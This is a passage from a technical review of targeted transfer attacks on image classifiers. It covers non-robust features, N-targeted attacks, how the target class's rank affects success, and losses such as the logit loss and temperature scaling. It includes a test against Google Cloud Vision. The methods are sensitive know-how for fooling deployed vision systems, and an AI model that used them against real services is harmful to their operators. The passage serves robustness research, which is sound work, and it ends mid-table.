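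The relabelling test also failed on his examples. With fixed targets, models trained on them scored 2.5% and 2.8% on ordinary test pictures, well below chance, while models trained on ordinary PGD examples scored 23.7% and 33.2%. The models trained on his examples had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, since they scored 75.9% and 70.8% on a test set with shifted labels.

In a published response, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such examples exist and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that the examples that failed to transfer were the same ones from which a new model learned nothing, as their account of transfer predicts. The exchange does not settle how much of a perturbation consists of shared features and how much is specific to the surrogate.

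### Sending two models to two classes

Non-robust features may explain why two models give the same wrong class, but it is less obvious how they could lead two similar models to give different ones. Waseda and colleagues propose that a single perturbation can contain features of several classes, which the models weigh differently. For example, if a perturbed cat picture contains both dog and frog features, one model might rely more on the dog features and classify it as a dog, while another relies more on the frog features and classifies it as a frog.

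Waseda and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model with two classes to show how the same features can fool one model and not another. Each input has *d* weak features, and each feature equals the class (+1 or −1) times a small number η, plus random noise of variance one. Two linear classifiers use all of the features. Classifier A gives them weights proportional to 1, 2, …, *d*, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse. With *d* = 1,000 and η = 0.11, both are right more than 99% of the time. An attacker then shifts the first 500 features by 2η, so that on average they point to the wrong class. Classifier A gives those features its smallest weights and is still right about 93% of the time, whereas classifier B gives them its largest weights and is right only about 7% of the time. The two models can't choose different wrong classes in this example because there is only one wrong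 class, but Waseda and colleagues argue that the same reasoning extends to that case when there are more classes.

To test the idea on real networks, they built examples that deliberately cause different mistakes. Their N-targeted attack gives each of *N* models its own target class *t*ᵢ and lowers the sum of the losses,

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(x', t_i) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

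At each of the attack's 100 steps, the attacker takes the current picture and computes the gradient of ResNet-18's loss for one class, such as "dog", and of VGG-16's loss for another, such as "frog". The attacker then adds the two gradients and moves the picture against the sum. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, the attacker shortens it to ε. Nakkiran's loss has the same form, except that the target is the true class for all the models but one.

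The attack worked very well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, 95.4% of the examples made ResNet-18 and VGG-16 each predict its own randomly chosen class. For two ResNet-18 models trained from the same initial weights, the success rate was 92.0%. On STL-10, it was at least 99% for every pair. Fashion-MNIST was harder, with rates between 46% and 93%.

These rates are not transfer rates, because the attacker used the gradients of both models. They also do not show that the perturbations contain features of two classes. Nakkiran had already made perturbations that caused one model to predict a chosen class while ten copies still predicted the true class, and new models trained on them learned almost nothing. Evidence for two sets of features has to come from retraining.

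### Retraining on the two sets of labels

Waseda and colleagues made an N-targeted example from every training picture and used the same altered pictures in two training sets. They labeled each picture in one set with the class chosen for the first attacked model, and in the other set with the class chosen for the second model. They trained new models on each set and tested them on ordinary pictures. If new models learn something useful from both sets, the altered pictures should contain features of both classes.

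The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly. Paired models with the same name were trained from the same initial weights.

| Attacked models | Labels | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's target | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's target | 10.2 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-18 twice | first model's target | 50.1 | 54.1 |
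| ResNet-18 twice | second model's target | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| VGG-16 twice | first model's target | 63.5 | 68.8 |
| VGG-16 twice | second model's target | 11.0 | 73.1 |

Accuracies were between 62% and 83% on Fashion-MNIST and between about 19% and 57% on STL-10. Waseda and colleagues write that accuracy was above the chance level of 10% for every pair of attacked models and both sets of labels. That overstates the 10.2% result, because a model that guesses would often score 10.2% by luck on 10,000 test pictures. The 11.0% result, which appears only in the supplement, is a little too high for luck alone, but a model with that accuracy is useless as a classifier.

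The two failures weaken the general claim that new models can learn both sets of features. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the features are there, since VGG-16 reached 71.0% and 73.1% on the same pictures and labels. The last two rows suggest that the failures aren't due to ResNet-18 being unable to learn the features that VGG-16 uses. Both of the attacked models there were VGG-16, and ResNet-18 learned well from the labels for one of them and not at all from the labels for the other. A training run that went wrong seems at least as likely an explanation for the failures. Repeated runs would help to settle this, but the published tables have only one accuracy for each setting.

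The lowest accuracies on STL-10 are also hard to interpret. Random labels make the visible content of the pictures nearly useless for predicting the label, but an attack may add small amounts of robust features that still help. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their random-target test on CIFAR-10 with a source model trained to resist attacks. Its adversarial examples should contain few predictive non-robust features, yet the new model trained on them still reached 25.2% accuracy. Some of the STL-10 accuracies are no higher than this, though most of the CIFAR-10 results are well above it.

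A larger limitation is that these examples are not made the way ordinary adversarial examples are. The N-targeted attack uses the gradients of both models to add features of two classes deliberately, whereas in an ordinary transfer attack the victim's different mistake is an accident. The retraining test therefore shows that different mistakes can arise from features of two classes, but not how often they do. A more direct test would be to collect ordinary adversarial examples that caused different mistakes, label them with the class the victim predicted, and see whether a new model could learn from them. Waseda and colleagues say that they do not attribute all mistakes of either kind to non-robust features.

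### Recounting the ensemble test

If different mistakes occur because models use non-robust features differently, as Waseda and colleagues propose, an ensemble attack should make them less common, because it favours features that several models share. They made targeted examples from 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with ten-step PGD, first on ResNet-18 alone and then on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together, and used VGG-16 as the victim.

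| | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 not fooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same mistake | 426 | 842 |

They report that the ensemble produced 416 more same mistakes and 34 fewer different mistakes, as they had predicted. However, they calculate their ratios using only the examples that fooled the surrogate, of which there were 4,586 without DenseNet-121 and 3,012 with it, so the result for different mistakes depends on which total one divides by.

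| Share | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Same mistakes, of examples that fooled the surrogate | 9.3% | 28.0% |
| Different mistakes, of examples that fooled the surrogate | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Same mistakes, of all 5,000 | 8.5% | 16.8% |
| Different mistakes, of all 5,000 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Different mistakes, of the victim's errors when both were fooled | 37.0% | 20.4% |

The different-mistake ratio went up under the definition that Waseda and colleagues use everywhere else. The raw count fell, but by little enough that sampling error could explain part of the drop, and there were also 1,574 fewer examples that could have counted as different mistakes. The claim that ensemble attacks reduce different mistakes therefore has little support here.

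The results better support their broader interpretation. When both models were fooled, the victim was much more likely to match the surrogate after the ensemble attack, with the share of different mistakes falling from 37.0% to 20.4%. Selection might explain some of this, since the examples that still fooled ResNet-18 may have come from easier pictures. It can't explain all of it, because matching mistakes also doubled as a share of the full 5,000. The ensemble attack fooled VGG-16 more often, and most of the additional errors matched the surrogate's wrong class, while the rate of different mistakes stayed about the same.

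Waseda and colleagues believe the ensemble attack failed 1,988 times on ResNet-18 because it gives up features that only ResNet-18 uses. But their N-targeted attack, with the same budget on CIFAR-10, sent ResNet-18 and VGG-16 to two different classes more than 90% of the time, which should be harder than sending both models to the same class. The N-targeted attack took 100 steps, whereas the ensemble attack took ten. The attacked images and one of the two models also differed, but many of the failures probably came from stopping the ensemble attack too early.

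### Later work on shared features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the features in adversarial examples are useful in general or only to models trained in a particular way. It compared a ResNet-18 trained on labelled pictures with one trained by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a model to represent altered versions of the same picture similarly. Adversarial examples hardly transferred between the two. Waseda and colleagues compared only models trained on labelled pictures, so the high rates of same mistakes they found may depend on the shared training method as well as the shared data.

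Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, look for a way to distinguish Nakkiran's kind of example, which they call adversarial bugs, from examples that use features of the data. They train four more copies of the attacked model from different initial weights and average the copies' predicted probabilities. They measure how far this average moves between the original picture and the adversarial example, and divide by the typical distance between the averages for ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation had almost no effect on the copies' output, and a score of 1 means that it changed the output as much as replacing the picture with one from the other class would.

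In a 100-step targeted attack on a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful examples scored below 0.10 at a budget of 3/255 per pixel value, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are therefore common at small budgets but nearly absent at larger ones, at least for attacks that aren't designed to find them.

This helps explain why Waseda and colleagues found that different mistakes stayed constant or increased as the perturbation grew. If those mistakes came mainly from bugs, they should have become rarer. The comparison is indirect because the two groups limited perturbations in different ways. Crawford and colleagues' score also rises whenever the copies' answer changes, whichever wrong class it changes to, so it can't distinguish shared mistakes from different ones.

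The same paper repeated both relabelling tests on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial examples gave test accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, close to or somewhat below the original figures. Examples made by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. The 11.3% is about as low as the two failures in the N-targeted experiment, so retraining accuracy alone can't show whether a set has no useful features or a new model failed to learn it.

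Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to finished adversarial examples. The attacked model still assigned 95.1% of the ordinary examples to the target class. Of the examples made by Nakkiran's method, it assigned only 3.9% to the target class and 85.7% to their true class. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that random resizing improved targeted transfer.

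*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial vulnerability comes from overlap between the features a network represents. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and a change along one also affects others. In small artificial networks with controlled overlap, PGD found the perturbations that the geometry predicted. Models trained on similar data also developed similar overlaps, which would explain transfer. If the overlaps are similar but not identical, the same perturbation could raise the score of one wrong class most in the surrogate and a different wrong class most in the victim.

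## How success depends on which target class is chosen

When an attack fools the victim model, the wrong class is usually one that the victim already rated highly for the unaltered picture. Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. Their result suggests that highly rated classes are easier to target than unlikely ones. Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank directly and found that the targeted transfer rate fell for lower-ranked targets.

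### Where transferred examples land

Ozbulak and colleagues began with the 19,025 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that all seven of their models classified correctly. Five of the models were convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two were vision transformers. Each model served as the surrogate in turn, with the other six as victims.

One attack was 50-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255. The other was Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small perturbation that raises the target's logit above all the others by a set margin. Both attacks aimed at a random class, but the analysis covered all 289,244 examples that a victim model misclassified, even if the model didn't predict the target class.

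The experimenters looked up the victim's five most probable classes for each unaltered picture. The first is always the true class, so the other four are wrong. The victim classified 71.1% of the examples as one of these four, and 59.6% as one of the two most probable of the four. If errors were spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes, these shares would be 0.4% and 0.2%. The paper's text gives the count behind the 71% as 215,717, which would be 74.6% of the examples. This is probably a misprint for 205,717, which would match the 71.1% in the tables.

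Few of these errors can have matched the attacker's target, because a random target is one of the four classes only 0.4% of the time. The attacks pushed the images towards arbitrary classes, but the victim models mostly mistook them for a class neighbouring the true one.

The method of collecting the examples probably raised the 71.1%. The examples came from an earlier study, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021). If an attack failed, the researchers tried another random target, up to five times. At every step they checked whether each of the other models had changed its prediction, and they kept the example with the smallest perturbation that worked. This favours classes just across the boundary from the true one, and an attack that ran to the end might have moved more images further.

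Many of the pictures were also easy to misclassify. Ordinary noise and contrast changes within the same limit changed at least one model's answer for 9,615 of them, about half.

### Errors between related classes

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. "Canine" is a branch of "mammalian", which is a branch of "organism". Ozbulak and colleagues counted how often the victim's wrong class came from the same group as the true class. Larger groups contain more errors by chance, so the table also gives the share expected if errors were spread evenly over all wrong classes. All figures after the number of classes are percentages.

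| Group of the true class | Classes in group | Errors within the group | Within the group, if spread evenly | Errors in the victim's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | 410 | 90.0 | 40.9 | 72.8 |
| Canine | 130 | 84.6 | 12.9 | 75.7 |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4 | 5.8 | 71.3 |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3 | 1.2 | 75.9 |
| Artifact | 522 | 89.3 | 52.2 | 70.2 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 80.0 |
| Device | 125 | 33.7 | 12.4 | 68.7 |
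| Building | 14 | 19.3 | 1.3 | 76.5 |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 63.8 |

Victim models misclassified most adversarial images of dogs as other dogs and most of those of birds as other birds, but they rarely misclassified one mechanism as another. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that errors stay within the group more often for living things than for artefacts. This holds for many of the smaller groups, but at the top of the class hierarchy the rates for the two branches are almost equal, at 90.0% and 89.3%. They also argue that many apparent successes of untargeted attacks are just plausible misclassifications.

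### Targets from second place to last

Zhao and colleagues ranked the classes by the model's prediction for the unaltered image and targeted the class at a chosen position. Position 1 is the true class, so position 2 is the most likely wrong class and position 1,000 the least likely. They used the set of 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and an attack that combined momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients.

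The comparison covers three losses: cross-entropy, Po+Trip and the logit loss. Po+Trip is an earlier alternative to cross-entropy. It combines a distance measure meant to keep the gradients from fading with a term that pushes the image away from its true class. The logit loss raises the target class's logit. The figures are targeted transfer rates in per cent.

| Target's position | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
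|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| 200th | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1,000th | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

Cross-entropy has the highest success rate of the three losses for second-ranked targets but the lowest for tenth-ranked ones. The logit loss has the highest rate for targets ranked tenth or lower, and its lead over cross-entropy grows to about 28 percentage points. Cross-entropy's lead of 6.1 points for second-ranked targets is unlikely to be due to chance, since the sampling error on the difference between two rates there is around 1.5 points with 1,000 images.

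The reversal may come from how each loss affects competing classes. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit and lowers the logits of competing classes. When the target is the second-ranked class, its main competitor is the true class, and the two probably share many features. For example, adding malamute features to a picture of a husky may also raise the husky logit, so lowering that logit at the same time helps.

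Zhao and colleagues do not name the surrogate and victim models for this experiment, but the pair was probably ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. With the targets assigned in the image set, that pair gave success rates of 42.6%, 54.7% and 72.5% for the three losses after 300 iterations, all within 1.5 points of the figures for the 500th position. No other single-surrogate pair in the paper has results close to those figures. If so, the ranking experiment covers only one surrogate and one victim, and the position at which the logit loss overtakes cross-entropy may differ for other models.

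Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found the same decline with a different kind of attack and named their models. In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, they change a picture until its features inside the surrogate have similar statistics to those of a picture from the target class. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures, 20 steps and a budget of about 18/255. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, their best version reached

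- 38.0% for second-ranked targets,
- 21.1% for the 10th position,
- 11.2% for the 100th,
- 5.1% for the 500th,
- 1.7% for the 1,000th.

The second-ranked target was hit about 22 times as often as the last-ranked one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the ratio was 3.6 for cross-entropy and 1.6 for the logit loss. Some of the difference arises because an attack that already succeeds on most pictures has less room to improve when the target gets easier. Still, the effect of rank depends on the attack as well as on the classes.

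### Random, most likely and least likely targets

Experimenters commonly choose targets by one of three rules: the likeliest wrong class, a random class or the least likely class.

Targeting the most likely wrong class measures the easiest case, which Zhao and colleagues treat as roughly equivalent to an untargeted attack. Some of the successes it counts may be errors that the attack did not steer toward that class. In Ozbulak and colleagues' data, the two most likely wrong classes together accounted for 59.6% of the errors even though the attacker had aimed at random classes, so one of those two ranks must have accounted for at least 29.8%. If the same held elsewhere, an attack that fooled the victim 90% of the time could hit the class at that rank in about 27% of cases without aiming at it. A simple control is to aim the same attack at random classes and count how often the victim still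 predicts the most likely wrong class. Testing only this target can also make a loss look best when it is the worst for nearly every other target, as the results for cross-entropy show.

With random targets, the success rate is an average over the class list, so it depends on which classes the list contains. On ImageNet, a random target is among the ten top-ranked classes less than 1% of the time, and it is a canine about 13% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a random target is the most likely wrong class one time in nine. Random targets are therefore a much harder test on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even before accounting for differences in the images or models.

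Gao and colleagues object that random targets make results fluctuate, because some targets are much harder than others. The fluctuation is small if each picture gets its own random target. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of the success rate is then at most 1.6 percentage points. Results can fluctuate more when experimenters draw a few targets and use them for all the pictures. If the true rates for individual targets typically differ from their average by 20 points, an average over ten targets has a standard error of about 6 points, however many pictures the experimenters attack.

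Random targets are also a poor way to compare weak attacks, because so few attempts succeed. In transfer from VGG-19 to ResNet-50, Gao and colleagues' best method succeeded on 28 of 5,000 images (0.56%) and the momentum attack on 34 (0.68%).

The least likely class is the closest to a worst case, and Kurakin and colleagues chose it to rule out trivial confusions between similar classes. But it is not typical even of unlikely classes. In Zhao and colleagues' table, the success rate for each loss falls by 4 to 6 percentage points between the 500th and 800th positions, then by 11 to 12 points between the 800th and the last. A low success rate on last-ranked targets can therefore understate how well an attack works against almost any other target. An attacker who would accept any of several harmful mistakes can also choose the easiest one.

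The last-ranked class may not be the hardest target for a given image, because the surrogate and victim may rank the unlikely classes differently, and a class with a low initial score may still be easy to reach with a strong perturbation. Identifying the hardest target with certainty requires testing every possible target class.

### Rank, meaning and appearance

An attack may seem more likely to succeed when the target is close to the original class. Gao and colleagues take this as prior knowledge, giving the example that a model is easier to fool into mistaking a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane. In slides from 2022, Zhao and colleagues illustrate their ranking with a picture of a cat, for which the first three classes are "tabby cat", "tiger cat" and "Egyptian cat", and the last is "airplane".

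In that example, the top-ranked classes are close to the original in three ways: the model gives them high scores, their names are related in meaning, and the animals look alike. These similarities do not always occur together. A Chihuahua and a St Bernard are both dogs but look very different. In Liu and colleagues' maps of the decision regions, all three ResNets first misclassified an anemone fish as an orange, which is unrelated in meaning but similar in colour.

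In Ozbulak and colleagues' figures, the victim's ranking of classes is a much steadier guide to its errors than WordNet is. Across all the groups they list, between about 60% and 80% of errors fell in the victim's top five classes, while the share within the same WordNet group ranged from 1.6% to over 90%. For mechanisms, 63.8% of errors fell in the top five but only 1.6% fell on another mechanism, so nearly all of the highly ranked wrong classes must have come from other groups. However, WordNet groups objects partly by function, and two objects from different groups may look alike or often appear in the same photographs. The figures can't show whether the victim was responding to appearance or to something else.

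They also describe which classes the errors fall into, not how often an attack succeeds when it targets a given class. Zhao and colleagues' experiment measures success but varies only the target's rank. A high-ranked target usually starts with a logit close to that of the true class, and it is also more likely to be related to the true class in meaning and similar in appearance. Any of these three factors could explain why success declines for lower-ranked targets. Some classes might also be hard targets for every image and happen to rank low for most of them.

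A better test would compare, for each picture, two targets with nearly the same rank, one related to the true class in WordNet and one unrelated. If the related target still succeeded more often, rank alone could not explain the difference. The same test could be done for appearance, using human ratings of how alike the classes look.

### Differences between individual classes

Few studies report targeted transfer for individual target classes, even among those from 2025 and 2026. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to make a single universal perturbation for a chosen target class. It reports success rates of up to 98.2% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, and up to 85.1% on ImageNet. These are overall rates, and success can differ greatly between targets.

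Universal perturbations would suit a comparison of target classes. For each target, the same perturbation is added to images from all the other classes, so the target's success rate averages over original classes both close to it and far from it. If two targets still had very different success rates, closeness to the original class would be an unlikely explanation. The results might not carry over to attacks that compute a new perturbation for every image, since different classes might be hard to target with those attacks.

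The original class also affects success, and its effect varies with the target. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?* (2021) tested victim models whose class lists differ from the surrogate's, so the attacker has to target a stand-in class on the surrogate, such as "lizard" to make the victim predict "snake". Averaged over six victims, success depended strongly on the original class, but the original classes that worked best for "snake" were not the ones that worked best for "beetle". The paper attributes this to unforeseen interactions between the features of the original image and those of the target class. If that is correct, no single ranking of target classes from easy to hard will hold for every image.

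A full test on ImageNet would target all 999 wrong classes for each picture. Zhao and colleagues report about one second per picture for 100 iterations on a single graphics card. At that speed, 1,000 pictures would take about twelve days, and 100 pictures just over one day. The smaller test would still give nearly 100 attempts for each target class, enough to estimate most classes' success rates to within about ten percentage points for one pair of models.

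## More iterations and a different loss

Early ImageNet tests suggested that targeted transfer was almost impossible without an ensemble. Two papers, from 2020 and 2021, attributed this partly to attackers using a loss poorly suited to targeted attacks and stopping after only about 20 steps.

### Why the gradient shrinks

Differentiating the cross-entropy loss for a target class *t* gives minus the gradient of the target's logit, plus an average of all the logits' gradients weighted by the class probabilities:

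$$\nabla_x J = -\nabla_x z_t + \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k = \sum_{k \neq t} p_k \, (\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_t).$$

The second form follows because the probabilities add up to one. A step against this gradient raises the target's logit relative to each rival class *k*, in proportion to the rival's probability. As the surrogate assigns more probability to the target, the rivals' probabilities fall and the gradient shrinks. If there is only one rival, its weight is 0.5 when its logit equals the target's and about 0.000045 when its logit is 10 lower.

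Li, Deng and colleagues argued in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) that small later gradients harm attacks with momentum, because the older gradients then dominate the running sum and each change to the picture is almost the same as the last. They call this noise curing. An untargeted attack only has to move away from the true class, so a fixed direction may suit it, but a targeted attack has to find a particular region and may need to change direction near the end.

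They also thought that an adversarial example could get close to the target class but stay so close to the true class that the victim model still classifies it correctly. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists this "restoring effect" and vanishing gradients as difficulties specific to targeted attacks.

Their replacement for cross-entropy is Po+Trip, which has one part for each problem. The first part is the Poincaré distance,

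$$d(u, v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v \rVert_2^2}{(1 - \lVert u \rVert_2^2)(1 - \lVert v \rVert_2^2)}\right),$$

where *u* is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and *v* has 0.9999 in the target's place and zeros elsewhere. This distance is defined inside a ball of radius one and grows very steeply near the surface. Since *v* lies just inside the surface, the gradient gets larger as the output approaches the target.

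The second part is a triplet loss, which compares the output's distance from the target class with its distance from the true class *y*:

$$\big[\, D(z, t) - D(z, y) + \gamma \,\big]_+, \qquad D(z, c) = 1 - \frac{|z_c|}{\lVert z \rVert_2}.$$

The bracket sets negative values to zero, so this term has no effect once the output is closer to the target than to the true class by at least the margin γ.

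Li and colleagues tested the losses on six ImageNet models, attacking each in turn with examples made on an ensemble of the other five. They took 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 16. The figures are targeted transfer rates in per cent, averaged over the six victim models, for attacks with random resizing and for attacks with blurred gradients.

| Loss | Random resizing | Blurred gradients |
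|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.1 | 30.6 |
| Poincaré distance | 35.9 | 38.3 |
| Poincaré distance and triplet loss | 38.0 | 39.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the Poincaré distance. When it was used alone, though, the victim model classified more images correctly, and adding the triplet loss reduced that number.

The cross-entropy attacks reached the target class on only about 81% of the images, even on the ensemble itself. On the rest, the ensemble still scored another class higher than the target, so the gradient can't have vanished and the attacks had not finished.

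### Three hundred steps instead of twenty

Zhao and colleagues mainly criticized earlier work for using too few iterations in targeted attacks. Researchers stopped at 20 or fewer, a habit carried over from untargeted attacks, whose success rates level off quickly. Targeted attacks keep improving for much longer, so comparing them before they converge can rank them wrongly. A real attacker also has little reason to stop so early.

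They also proposed the logit loss:

$$L = -z_t, \qquad \nabla_x L = -\nabla_x z_t.$$

No probability multiplies this gradient, so it does not shrink as the surrogate becomes certain.

The table gives targeted transfer rates in per cent after 20, 100 and 300 steps. All the attacks used momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients, with one surrogate model and a perturbation budget of 16.

| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
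|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
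| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

The two changes work much better together than apart. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss adds 2.4 percentage points at the usual 20 steps, a gain that an experimenter would probably have thought too small to report. Increasing the number of steps under cross-entropy adds 15.7 points, and making both changes adds 45.6.

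The choice of models still matters more than either change. Even with 300 steps and the logit loss, transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 is only 9.4%, and Inception-v3 is also a poor surrogate. Zhao and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Inception-v3 may be hard to attack by transfer because of its unusual design, with convolutions of several sizes and two auxiliary classifiers. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 may be better surrogates because of their skip connections, which pass signals around layers.

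Extra steps also erased the lead over cross-entropy that Li and colleagues had found for Po+Trip. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with six similar models, five in the ensemble and one as the victim. After 20 steps, the average success rates were 51.6% for cross-entropy, 56.8% for Po+Trip and 57.8% for the logit loss. After 100 steps, they were 87.7%, 84.4% and 88.1%. This was an easy test because the ensembles contained models closely related to the victim. When no surrogate resembled the victim, the logit loss did far better than the other two losses.

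They also sent examples made on an ensemble of four different architectures to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. They counted a targeted success if the service's labels included the target class or a class with a similar meaning. Out of 100 pictures, cross-entropy succeeded on 7, Po+Trip on 8 and the logit loss on 18. The true class disappeared from the labels for 51, 44 and 51 pictures, respectively. The logit loss did no better than cross-entropy at hiding the true class, but did better at getting the service to return the target or a similar class. The sample is small, and the difference between 7 and 18 is about 2.4 standard errors if one treats the two results as independent.

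### A margin that stops growing

In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), Weng, Luo and colleagues made 50 adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with each loss and tracked the margin between the target's logit and the highest non-target logits over the 300 steps. Under cross-entropy, this margin grew quickly at first and then levelled off, after which these logits all fell together. Po+Trip behaved similarly but plateaued a little later. Under the logit loss, the margin kept growing, although the highest non-target logits also rose a good deal.

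A wide margin on the surrogate should help because the victim's boundaries are in slightly different places. An example that only just reaches the target class on one model may fall short on another. Weng and colleagues tried three ways of keeping the margin growing:

- Temperature: divide all the logits by a constant *T* before the softmax. If the attack would normally stall at a margin of 10, then with *T* = 5 it should stall at about 50.
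- Margin: divide the logits by the current gap between the two highest. The gap after division is then always 1, so the target's probability stays below 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73, however far ahead the target gets.
- Angle: drop cross-entropy, and reduce the angle between the surrogate's final features for the picture and the weights that its last layer uses for the target class. This removes any effect of the lengths of the two vectors.

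They used the same images and models as Zhao and colleagues and averaged five runs. The table gives targeted transfer rates in per cent after 300 steps.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7 | 29.1 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Logit | 71.8 | 62.4 | 10.9 | 13.9 |
| Temperature, *T* = 5 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
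| Margin | 76.5 | 65.7 | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| Angle | 77.2 | 65.2 | 11.1 | 0.5 |
| *T* = 5 with angle | 82.4 | 72.2 | 13.1 | 2.3 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, all three remedies improve on the logit loss by a few points, and combining temperature with angle helps further. With VGG-16, the angle remedy does about as badly as ordinary cross-entropy, and Weng and colleagues don't explain why. They recommend the margin remedy for general use because it needs no tuning and works about as well as the best temperature on each surrogate.

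Margin size alone can't explain how well an attack transfers, since the logit loss also produces a very large margin but transfers less well from ResNet-50 than *T* = 5 does. Weng, Luo and Li (2024) write in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* that earlier remedies of this kind neglected the standard deviation of the logits, and they propose one that accounts for both the margin and the standard deviation.

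### What a vanishing gradient can and can't explain

All these papers attribute cross-entropy's poor results partly to vanishing gradients. But sign steps do not depend on the gradient's size, and standard momentum divides it out, so it is not obvious how a small gradient could weaken the attack.

A little algebra makes the difficulty clearer. Let *M* be the target's lead over all its rivals taken together,

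$$M = z_t - \log \sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}.$$

The cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through *M*:

$$J = \log(1 + e^{-M}), \qquad \nabla_x J = -(1 - p_t)\, \nabla_x M.$$

Only the factor 1 − *p*ₜ vanishes. It is a positive number that multiplies the whole gradient, so it doesn't affect the signs, and the division in the momentum formula cancels it. Blurring the gradient doesn't change this. With one surrogate and exact arithmetic, a cross-entropy attack therefore takes the same steps as an attack that maximises *M*, whose gradient does not vanish. In the example with one rival 10 logits behind, the weight of 0.000045 cancels and the rival counts in full.

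What remains is a difference in direction. Written out,

$$\nabla_x M = \nabla_x z_t - \sum_{k \neq t} q_k \nabla_x z_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_t},$$

where *q*ₖ is rival *k*'s share of the probability that the target does not have. Both losses raise the target's logit. Cross-entropy also pushes the rivals down, mostly the strongest one, and continues to do so at full strength after they have stopped mattering on the surrogate.

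Temperature changes these shares. Suppose three rivals have logits of 10, 5 and 0. At *T* = 1 the first has 99.3% of the total. At *T* = 5 the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and at *T* = 100 they are nearly equal. At very high temperatures the attack pushes all the rivals down by the same small amount. Weng and colleagues point out that this has almost no net effect, because the last layer's weights for all the classes add up to roughly zero. Only the push towards the target remains, as in the logit loss. Their results after 300 steps closely match this. The figures are targeted transfer rates to DenseNet-121 in per cent.

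| Surrogate | *T* = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
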